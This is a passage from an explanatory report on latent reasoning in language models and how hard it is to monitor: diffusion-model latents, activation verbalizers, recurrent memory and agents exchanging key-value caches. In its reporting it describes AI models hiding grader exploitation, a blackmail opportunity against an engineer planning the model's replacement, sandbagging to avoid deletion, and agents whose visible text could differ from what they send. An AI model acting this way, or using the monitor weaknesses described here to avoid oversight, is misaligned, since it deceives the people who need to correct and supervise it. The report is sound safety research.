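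It is also unclear whether Coconut helps larger models much. Its advantage over answering immediately was about 18 points in GPT-2, 5.7 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.4 points in one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on language makes it harder for larger models to switch to latents. Developers have little reason to give up written reasoning for gains this small, but a better method could change that.

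The success at decoding latents may not carry over to such a method. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learn from correct written solutions, which probably encourages latents that resemble the written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during their original training, with less influence from written language. The tools also work best on content that fits in a single token, such as the number 24, so they would work less well on a plan to mislead a user, which takes more than one token to express.

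## Latents that can be translated into words

Coconut feeds its last hidden state back into the model, and its design doesn't require that state to resemble words. A developer who wants readable latents can restrict what they may contain or train a separate model to translate them. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from 2026, restricts its latents to mixtures of word vectors. Anthropic has trained translators for the activations of its Claude models.

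### How DiffusionGemma writes

Gemma 4, an ordinary language model, writes one token at a time and can't go back to change it. DiffusionGemma adapts the same architecture to draft a canvas of 256 tokens at once and revise all of it up to 48 times. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe the procedure:

1. The model reads the prompt once and stores its keys and values. The canvas starts as 256 random tokens, each with a latent that starts at zero.
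2. A small network transforms each latent, and the model adds the result to the embedding (the input vector) of the token at the same position.
3. The canvas passes through the transformer's layers, where every position can attend to every other, including later ones. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
4. The system turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token for each position. It keeps the draws where the model is most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
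5. The same probabilities produce the new latents, and the process repeats from step 2.

In every round, the system decides again which tokens to keep, so no token is final until the end. It usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, once the predictions are confident and have stopped changing. For a longer text, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

The latents come from this equation:

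$$S^{t}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\ell^{t}}{\tau_t}\right)W_E$$

Here ℓ is the table of scores in round *t*, τ is a number between 0.8 and 0.4, and W_E holds one embedding for each token in the vocabulary. The latent at each position is therefore a soft mixture of tokens.

A latent of this kind can only be a weighted average of token embeddings, and the most likely tokens contribute most. Dividing the scores by τ strengthens this effect. A token that scores one point higher than another normally gets 2.7 times the other's probability, but about 12 times when τ is 0.4. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the latent is almost identical to that token's embedding.

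That makes the latents easier to read but doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. The vocabulary has far more tokens than a latent has numbers, so tiny weights on thousands of unlikely tokens could in principle encode information that nobody would recognise.

### Whether people can read the mixtures

Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point, depends heavily on whether these latents count as readable. Engels and colleagues used an automatic calculator to find upper limits on this depth for a context of 256,000 tokens.

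| Model | Rounds between readable points | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the matching ordinary model | — | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the latents are readable | 1 | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 48 | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's depth is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of the matching model. The higher figure assumes all 48 rounds and would be about a third as large with the usual 12 to 16. The ratios are more informative than the totals, because the calculator counts a sorting operation that the researchers say adds no real depth. That is probably why the larger Gemma 4 31B, which doesn't need this operation, has a total of only 13,750.

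Engels and colleagues tested whether the latents carry anything besides a few likely tokens. At every position in every round, they kept the most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. On programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the model did as well as the unmodified one when they kept only the top eight tokens, or only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03. At most 33 tokens can reach that threshold at once, and often just one does.

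This is stronger evidence than a successful decoding, because it shows that the model can work without everything the researchers removed. But they left the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens in place. As with leakage in concept bottleneck models, the model could interpret a probability of 0.61 for a token differently from 0.63. Rounding the probabilities to a few levels and repeating the tests would show whether such differences matter.

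The researchers also used 800 real user prompts to check what the surviving tokens were. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at its position or within ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens were explained even in the first rounds, so the mixtures mostly contain early guesses at the text.

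But the criterion is loose. With 21 positions and up to 51 acceptable tokens for each, more than a thousand different tokens could count as explained, and common words and commas would often match by chance. A comparison with guesses from unrelated texts would show how often this happens.

The top-eight rule was less reassuring because many of the tokens were unrelated to the final text, especially in late rounds. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, so the other seven are probably noise, though Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning. The 0.03 threshold is therefore the better basis for calling the latents readable.

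### What the monitoring tests covered

Engels and colleagues compared how well a monitor could judge DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 from their chains of thought and final answers. They used the 12 sets of problems OpenAI released from its 2025 monitorability tests and found the two models similarly monitorable.

Only six of the 12 sets allowed a comparison. In four of these, the researchers add something to a question, such as a hint or the user's opinion, and the monitor must detect its influence. In the other two, the monitor checks whether the reasoning uses a theorem that the solution requires. In five of the excluded sets, at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in the prompt, and in the sixth, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The result is least informative about the behaviour that would worry an overseer most, because the excluded sets include tests of whether a model deliberately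 answers wrongly to avoid deletion and whether it lies about finishing a task.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, so this probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage.

The length of the canvas matters more for interpreting the result, because the model passes only finished text from one canvas to the next. A chain of thought of 2,560 tokens takes ten canvases, and across them DiffusionGemma reasons much like an ordinary model. The researchers accept that it may be harder to monitor within a single canvas, and suggest new tests in which all the reasoning fits into fewer than 256 tokens.

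### Understanding the snapshots but not the process

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, the ability to understand each draft, from algorithmic transparency, the ability to reconstruct how the model got from one draft to the next. Word order helps somewhat with this reconstruction in an ordinary chain of thought, because no token can depend on a later one, but in a canvas the last word can influence the first.

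One prompt asked DiffusionGemma to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning. In the fourth round, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two limits, and changed the answer to 8. (The squares run from 21² to 28², and counting 400 itself would give 9.) Someone who read only the finished text could easily conclude that the model had the answer from the start.

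The model didn't always correct itself this way. It sometimes settled on an answer before its reasoning was complete, especially when changing the answer would have shifted all the words after it.

The drafts also show planning that doesn't appear in the final text. When asked for two sentences about photosynthesis, the model predicted after one round, with near certainty, that everything beyond position 55 would be empty. The finished answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, the model often settled the central loop before the variables that appear above it.

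At an early stage of the problem about squares, the canvas held two versions of the response at once, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. All the later words were one position further along in the second version. Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning because the model can apparently hold several candidate passages at once, and a monitor might struggle to tell which guesses belong together. However, they saw this only when the versions differed in spacing, and found no convincing case of two passages with different meanings.

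The case that matters most for oversight involved a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The model had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need 13 to calculate the next term, 21. DiffusionGemma often solved the problem by writing the 3, using it to calculate the following terms and then replacing it with "Gold". A monitor could find this step in the drafts but not in the finished text.

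A monitor given the drafts would have much more text to process. Sixteen rounds of 256 positions produce 4,096 leading guesses for every 256 tokens of text, not counting alternatives. Engels and colleagues also don't know how common these behaviours are. They struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers inside a round, so they found readable points only between rounds.

### How the result could stop holding

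Engels and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other latent-reasoning models. The result relies on a design that pulls the latents towards token embeddings, and a model that passed raw hidden states between rounds would not have that pull. Much larger canvases could let a model finish a complicated chain of reasoning before it produced any final text.

Further training could undo the result even if the design stayed the same. The researchers are particularly concerned about extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome. Such training would favour any use of the mixtures that produced more correct answers, including a private code in the small weights. One proposed experiment would train DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between rounds and keep that reasoning out of its answer. If the top-token test still found the reasoning, that would be much better evidence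 than the present results, which come from a model with no known incentive to hide anything.

### Describing an activation in words

Most latents are not mixtures of token embeddings, so people need some other way to translate them, and they have no correct translations to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this with two models. A verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

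$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. Anthropic explains in a summary of the work that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes, but they can check whether the description is good enough to rebuild the activation.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. At first they can't do the task, so the researchers train them on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Nothing rewards it for being truthful or clear, although a penalty discourages it from drifting away from ordinary language.

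The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike SIM-CoT's decoder, which also shapes the latents it reads, the verbalizer leaves the original model unchanged, so that model can't adapt to it. But a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained. If the difference between an honest and a deceptive plan affects only a small part of an activation, a description can omit that difference and score almost as well.

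A description also covers only one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. In an ordinary transformer, information can also travel through other positions, so this point is not a bottleneck. The method might cover more of the computation in a model whose reasoning passes through a few latents, and Engels and colleagues suggest trying it on DiffusionGemma.

### How Anthropic checked the descriptions

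On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, although some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers then tried to change behaviour by editing descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse",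 the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't specify an odd or even answer, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

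Descriptions have also led to findings that people could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and found them.

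The hardest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent with access to descriptions could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, but an agent using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably.

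This success may not come entirely from reading activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the fictional study, and it may have recalled some of that knowledge. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead, but it weakens the claim that the activation itself contained the explanation. The result also depended on the layer, since verbalizers trained on a later layer often mentioned particular flaws but not the scoring system behind them.

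The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When they made the prompts more realistic, the share of transcripts flagged fell or stayed the same. The descriptions therefore seem to track the model's recognition of tests, but the percentages don't measure how strongly it suspects one, because the choice of 50 points is arbitrary.

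### What the descriptions invent

The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly level through training. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer reported a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage never named. Most false claims were similarly wrong in detail but related to the subject. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

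Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for repeated themes and use other methods to confirm anything important. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstructor's output more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

These error rates cover only claims about the input, which people can check against the original text. An overseer cares more about claims such as "the model intends to mislead the grader", which nobody can check that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer a plausible intention from the topic and the situation even if the activation doesn't contain one.

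### Whether the text could become a code

Redwood Research does not count text passed between two such models as readable, because it could become an arbitrary code. For instance, a particular choice of adjectives could signal that the reconstructor should set certain numbers high.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before the reconstructor saw them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording or order, so the descriptions probably convey most of their information through their meaning.

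But a code can also be built from meanings. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a passage mentions a certain Korean king when it doesn't, and the reconstructor uses this to produce an activation typical of Korean history. Translating the description into French would preserve this false claim. Something like this seems to happen, because deleting false claims related to the subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions also lowered the score substantially. The researchers point out that such rewriting removes information, so the drop doesn't prove that a code exists, but it does show that the reconstructor was using statements that can't all be true.

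More training could make the problem worse. In early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Even in the successful runs, the writing steadily got worse. The researchers think that enough optimisation would probably produce a code, so the reconstruction score can't be the only measure of a good translation. Developers would have to repeat the paraphrase tests and check claims against known facts each time they trained a verbalizer further.

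### Translation as a basis for monitoring

Anthropic used descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An audit can examine a few transcripts closely, but a monitor has to catch misbehaviour as it happens. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, and that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations has become more urgent. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey is concerned that people who read only outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally.

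Compute limits how much of a transcript a translator can describe. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and an agent's transcript can be far longer. A monitor would have to select which passages to translate, perhaps by first using a probe that takes little compute to find suspicious ones.

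In one of the 16 evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the sampled descriptions mentioned such a suspicion. Reading more descriptions might not have been enough, because even those of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A monitor that relied only on translated activations would have missed suspicions that were visible in the chain of thought.

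## Memory modules and latent messages between agents

A monitor that translates activations has to select the relevant ones, which may come from much earlier in an agent's work or from another agent. Memory here means any state that a model keeps after one forward pass and can use in a later one. Some forms of memory are much easier for a person to read than others.

### Kinds of memory

| Memory | What it holds | How the model finds an entry | Can a person read an entry? |
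| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text notes | Sentences in a file or in the context | Reads or searches the text | Yes |
| Key-value cache | A key and a value for each token in each layer | Compares a query with every key | Not directly, but each entry belongs to a known token |
| Fixed-size recurrent state (Mamba, gated DeltaNet) | Matrices that blend everything read so far | Multiplies a matrix by a query | No, because entries share the same numbers |
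| Memory tokens or stored activations (Recurrent Memory Transformer) | Latents carried from one stretch of text to the next | Attends to them | Only with a probe or translator |
| Weights updated while the model runs (Titans, test-time training) | Changes to part of the network | Runs the changed network | No, because there are no separate entries |
| Learned lookup tables (memory layers, DeepSeek's Engram) | Vectors fixed in training | Matches a query or the latest tokens to an entry | Not directly, but an overseer can record which entry the model used |

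Unlike the other kinds, lookup tables are read-only while the model works, so they can hold facts from training but not a plan the model made an hour ago.

The key-value cache is the most orderly kind of unreadable memory. If a model attends strongly to the cache entry for the word "delete", an overseer can at least identify the word, although the entry may also hold information about earlier words. The cache grows with the text, so long tasks take a lot of memory and compute. Mamba and gated DeltaNet avoid this growth by keeping a fixed-size state. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) groups Titans and test-time training with these recurrent memories because some such designs replace the state matrix with a small neural network.

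### Two entries in one matrix

Arithmetic with a 2 × 2 matrix shows why a fixed-size state is hard to read. The simplest way to store a value *v* under a key *k* is to multiply every number in the key by every number in the value and add the resulting table to the matrix M. To read, the model multiplies the matrix by a key:

$$M\leftarrow M+k\,v^{T},\qquad \text{reading}=M^{T}k$$

Start with a matrix of zeros. Store (4, 1) under the key (1, 0) and (2, 3) under the key (0, 1):

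$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row holds one value, and reading with (1, 0) returns exactly (4, 1). This works because the dot product of the keys is 0.

Now suppose the second key is (0.6, 0.8), so that its dot product with the first is 0.6. The same two writes give

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.2&2.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading with the first key returns (5.2, 2.8), which is the correct value plus 0.6 times the other one.

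Mamba-2 adds pairs to a fading state in roughly this way, as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) explains, while gated DeltaNet first reads what is already stored under the key and writes only a correction. *MemJev* (2026), which uses gated DeltaNet as a visual memory for an agent, gives a rule equivalent to this one:

$$M_i=\alpha_iM_{i-1}+\beta_i\,k_i\left(v_i-\alpha_iM_{i-1}^{T}k_i\right)^{T}$$

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that fades the old contents, and β sets the strength of the correction. With both set to 1, the model finds (2.4, 0.6) under the second key before it writes there, so it adds only the difference, (−0.4, 2.4). The matrix becomes

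$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3.76&2.44\\-0.32&1.92\end{pmatrix}$$

The second key now returns exactly (2, 3), but the first returns (3.76, 2.44) instead of (4, 1), so all the error is in the older entry.

An overseer who sees only this matrix cannot tell which keys the model used or what it stored under them. Storing (3.76, 2.44) under (1, 0) and (−0.32, 1.92) under (0, 1) would produce the same matrix, as would many other sets of keys and values. An overseer who already knows a key can look up the value stored under it.

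Erasing an entry is difficult for the same reason. If we delete the second entry by writing zeros under its key, the first key then returns (2.56, 0.64), only 64% of the value originally stored there. So even when we can easily find where a compact memory is stored, it can be hard to separate its individual entries.

The states of real models are much larger. *MemJev*'s model has 24 gated DeltaNet layers, each with 32 matrices of size 128 × 128. Its state holds about 12.6 million numbers, or 48 MiB, whether the model has processed a hundred tokens or a million. Each matrix can hold at most 128 keys without any overlap between them.

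### What the recurrent state does

Many recent open models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers and so have both a recurrent state and a key-value cache. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a text. They then deleted either the cache or the recurrent state and asked a question.

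With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list, but with only the recurrent state their accuracy fell to zero, even for very short lists. When the text was instead an instruction to answer in a certain language, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the cache.

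Some of these failures could occur because models don't normally run with one store deleted. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer used the fact from the first text and the language requested in the second.

With only the cache, a model could correctly name the language it had been told to use and still answer in English. An overseer might ask an agent to repeat a rule to check whether the agent remembers it. Afendulev and colleagues did not test whether safety rules work like language rules, but if they do, an agent could pass this check even though the part of its memory that controls its behaviour no longer holds the rule.

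The recurrent state also produced false memories. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this state tended to report that "sleep" had been on the list. They made the same kind of error with "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". This resembles the blending in the matrix example, where related keys return parts of each other's values. If an overseer asked the model what was in its recurrent memory, the answer would include some items that were never in the text.

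Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers help determine which item the attention layers look up. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for one value. They then replaced the output of one group of recurrent layers at the last token with the output from a prompt about a different key. The model answered the other question in 97–99% of cases. Copying the group's recurrent state also redirected the lookup, so this state holds information about which item to look up.

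Simply removing the group's output would have suggested that the group hardly mattered. In the main format, accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer after the usual layer failed to locate the right entry. An overseer who tests memories by deleting them can therefore overlook one that normally controls the result.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found a weaker effect when they looked for facts that a recurrent layer retrieves on its own. Their questions needed two steps, such as finding a ball that belongs to Alice when Alice is in the garden. After the last attention layer, they swapped in recurrent memory that held a different fact. In some hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer that matched the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7, which would raise a probability of 10% to between 13% and 23%. They found no such retrieval in three of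 the seven hybrids tested, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference, so an overseer would have to test each model separately.

### Editing a memory

Probes can recover some information from a recurrent state. *S0 Tuning* (2026) trained a probe on the recurrent state of a hybrid model that had just read a programming problem, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on information relevant to the task. A probe on the ordinary hidden states reached 0.90, but the gap is too small to show that the recurrent state is easier to read.

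In the same paper's main experiment, the researchers trained the state from which the recurrent layers start. This raised the share of programming problems solved from 48.8% to 72.2% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 32.1% to 76.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model. A saved starting state can thus change a model's behaviour considerably without appearing in the prompt or the ordinary weights, so an auditor who received only those two would be testing a different system.

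Other edits affect the whole memory at once. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) changed one number for each recurrent matrix in Qwen3.5-4B, 768 in total, to make old information fade faster. This reduces the contribution of every past write, so it can't remove a password while keeping the instruction that came just before it.

None of these experiments erased one chosen entry and checked that the rest was intact, which a developer would need to do after finding something dangerous in an agent's memory. They also used small dictionaries, short lists and school-style problems, where the researchers knew what to look for. There is much less evidence about whether people can find or remove individual entries in memory tokens or in weights that change while a model runs. A developer can delete a sentence from text notes and see that it is gone, although the model may have copied its content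 elsewhere.

### How memory lengthens unread computation

A memory that people can't read may also let a model reason for longer between readable points. Redwood Research classifies the main kinds of memory by how much they add to opaque serial depth.

Text notes don't create a longer path, however many an agent writes, and neither do written summaries of a long context. An ordinary key-value cache doesn't either, because each layer reads only the entries made by the same layer.

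In Mamba and DeltaNet, each new state depends on the last, but the updates are linear in the old state, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, as it does with the terms of a long sum. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 steps. Each DeltaNet round multiplies matrices, which takes about 8 steps for 128 × 128 matrices, or roughly 136 steps in total for one layer. Redwood Research therefore considers the increase in steps moderate for both designs and somewhat larger for DeltaNet.

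A moderate increase in depth may still reduce how much a model has to write. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a formal task that a hybrid can solve with less written working than an attention-only model needs. A pure DeltaNet model with a small state can't solve the task at all, however much it writes. The theorem covers only this task, so it doesn't predict how much less a hybrid would write on ordinary work.

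Stored activations can add much more depth. If an agent saves latents at the end of each session and feeds them into the next, each session can build on unreadable results from the one before, so the unread path grows with the number of sessions. Redwood Research finds this somewhat less worrying than continuous thoughts because the loop runs more slowly. It suggests that an alternative measure could ignore loops that run only once a day or once a week. That would make sense if the concern is quick hidden reasoning, but it would miss a plan that an agent develops over months.

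### The disagreement about test-time training

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it works on a task. The simplest version, called dynamic evaluation, trains the model to predict each new piece of text as it reads. Redwood Research counts these updates as opaque steps but says this is debatable.

The argument for counting them rests on backpropagation. An update depends on what the top layers computed and can change the bottom layers. In principle, the weights could be arranged so that each update carries the top layers' results back to the bottom in a usable form. Redwood Research doubts that anyone could rule this out in advance for a particular design.

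However, a model won't necessarily learn to use such a channel. In dynamic evaluation, the updates improve predictions of the text, but the original training never optimises them as messages to later forward passes. One could reasonably argue that a model is unlikely to learn to use this process to reason, and Redwood Research accepts that a different definition might exclude dynamic evaluation.

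That defence is much weaker for meta-learned test-time training. An outer training process runs the model through many of its own updates, measures its performance afterwards, and backpropagates through all the updates. This directly rewards the model for recording information in its weights in whatever form helps later. Redwood Research gives the example of TTT-E2E, a method for handling long contexts, and thinks a scaled-up version could be about as dangerous as a model that occasionally feeds its latents back to itself.

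The length of the unread path depends on how often the model updates its weights. If a model whose forward pass has a depth of 5,160 updates its weights after every 1,024 tokens of a 131,072-token text, it makes 128 updates. The unread path could run through 128 forward passes, or about 660,000 steps, not counting the backward passes. With only two updates, the path's length would be closer to that of a looped model with a few loops.

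To narrow the disagreement, researchers could give a model a problem whose intermediate result forms only in its top layers, prevent it from writing the result down, and test whether a weight update makes the result available to the bottom layers. They could compare dynamic evaluation with a meta-learned version on the same problem.

Redwood Research doesn't count training that a company does between tasks, because it treats such training as separate from the model's reasoning. This distinction is easy to apply when a model gets an update every few months, but it would be harder with an agent retrained every night on that day's work.

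### Agents that exchange latents

One agent's latents can also become another agent's input. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys 18 methods for doing this and sorts them by whether agents send embeddings, hidden states or key-value caches. The usual motives are speed and accuracy, since writing and rereading text takes time and loses information.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which agents reason and communicate almost entirely without text. In one version, four copies of the same model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each agent produces a series of continuous thoughts and passes its whole key-value cache to the next agent, which continues as if it had read the same material itself.

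LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate on average than the same arrangement of agents exchanging text, and 4.6% more accurate in a version where specialists reported to a summariser. It also ran about four times as fast and produced 70.8–83.7% fewer tokens. On 30 competition problems from 2025, Qwen3-14B agents scored 60.0% with 44,618 tokens when they exchanged text, and 63.3% with 11,402 tokens when they used LatentMAS. LatentMAS therefore solved one more problem, and a monitor would have about three-quarters less text to read.

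Agents can also be different models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache for use by another. Accuracy was about 3–5% higher than when the models communicated in text, and answers came 2.5 times as fast. In one comparison, the sending model wrote an average of 80 tokens when using text and none when sharing its cache. Cache-to-Cache needs both models to have the same context. Agents usually have different contexts, and *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) extended the idea to that case.

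### What the shared caches carry

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that one agent passed information to another. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested for this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different example. If the receiver uses what the sender computed about the current question, its accuracy should fall.

In one test, only the sender saw a list of made-up names and code words, and the receiver had to answer a four-option question about it. With the right cache, LatentMAS agents built on Qwen3-8B answered almost every question correctly. When the cache came from a sender that had read an irrelevant list, accuracy was 23–25%, about chance. When the cache came from another example, about 64% of answers matched that example's answer. So the channel can transmit private facts almost perfectly, and the receiver often uses them even when they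 are wrong.

The receiver could solve the school maths and science questions alone, and changing the cache it received made little difference. For all three sizes of Qwen3, the effect was smaller than the 2.8-point gain Zou and colleagues reported. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver's performance seems to have depended more on the cache looking normal than on its content. Zou and colleagues' benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that their agents exchange useful information.

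Other channels carried much less. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the released version of Cache-to-Cache transmitted the private facts. KVComm, which shares only some layers, gave an advantage of about 9 points over a mismatched cache. An overseer would need to run this kind of test on each system, because a shared cache could carry anything from no usable message to a nearly perfect one.

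### Why depth misses much of the loss

Sharing a cache can leave opaque serial depth almost unchanged, because the receiver is in the same position as a single model that has read both agents' contexts. Doubling the context adds only one step per layer under the formula for an ordinary transformer, which would raise the depth of a 60-layer model from 5,160 to 5,220.

But agents that would otherwise have communicated in words no longer do. A researcher who measured only depth would see a change of about 1%, even if all the messages between the agents had disappeared from the record. LatentMAS also adds depth through its continuous thoughts. If three agents in a row produce 40 continuous thoughts each, the unread path runs through about 120 forward passes.

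Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, the total amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. By this measure, 1,000 agents that exchange latents count as one system with 1,000 times as much unread computation as a single agent, while agents that exchange text are counted separately. Redwood recommends that companies avoid building groups that exchange latents, even if they can't avoid deeply recurrent models. It also warns that once a company has deeply recurrent models, it may be very easy to make them exchange latents.

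### What an investigator could recover

After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could read the agents' message board. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, the ordinary logs would still contain the original instructions, the commands each agent ran and any final answers. They might also record when each message was sent and how large it was. But they would not contain any readable instructions from one agent to another.

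Saving the caches would help, but they are large. A 36-layer model that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token per layer needs about 1.5 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens, while the text takes about 40 kilobytes. In systems like LatentMAS, each message also includes the caches of all earlier agents, so messages grow along the chain, as *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) points out. Compression would save space but might discard information an investigator needed.

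A developer may not have to save every cache. In LatentMAS, the sender's cache depends only on the sender's inputs and weights, so anyone who has both can recompute it, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Outside investigators without the weights can't do this. If a model changes its weights as it works, the developer would also need a copy of the weights from when the model produced the cache, or a complete record of everything that changed them.

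LatentMAS also has a debug mode in which each agent writes a text alongside its latents. In one case, the refiner wrongly wrote that a doll cost as much as three action figures and a toy car, and the solver made the same mistake. Zou and colleagues checked 100 such texts. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the answer was wrong.

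This makes the debug text useful for finding mistakes, but it doesn't show that the text describes the latents. The same model, given the same problem and context, would probably make many of the same mistakes whether or not its text reflected the message it sent. The next agent never receives the text, so an agent could mislead an overseer by writing one thing and sending another. A better test would give the sender a secret that only the receiver needs and check whether the debug text reveals it.

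Investigators would also need to know that a saved cache is genuine. A person can at least check the words of an altered message against other records, but an altered cache looks like any other table of numbers. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that breaks if anyone alters a cache on its way between agents. An intact watermark would show that the cache arrived unchanged, but investigators would still have to work out what the message meant.

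Users and outside auditors may not know that a product works this way. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in latents, store shared memories as latents, or receive parts of one another's caches.

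## Whether monitors lose accuracy when reasoning is latent

An overseer who can't read a model's latents may still be able to tell what influenced its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They added a hint to a question and had monitors judge whether it had changed the model's answer, then compared how well the monitors did when the model reasoned in text, in latents or not at all.

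### What counts as relying on a hint

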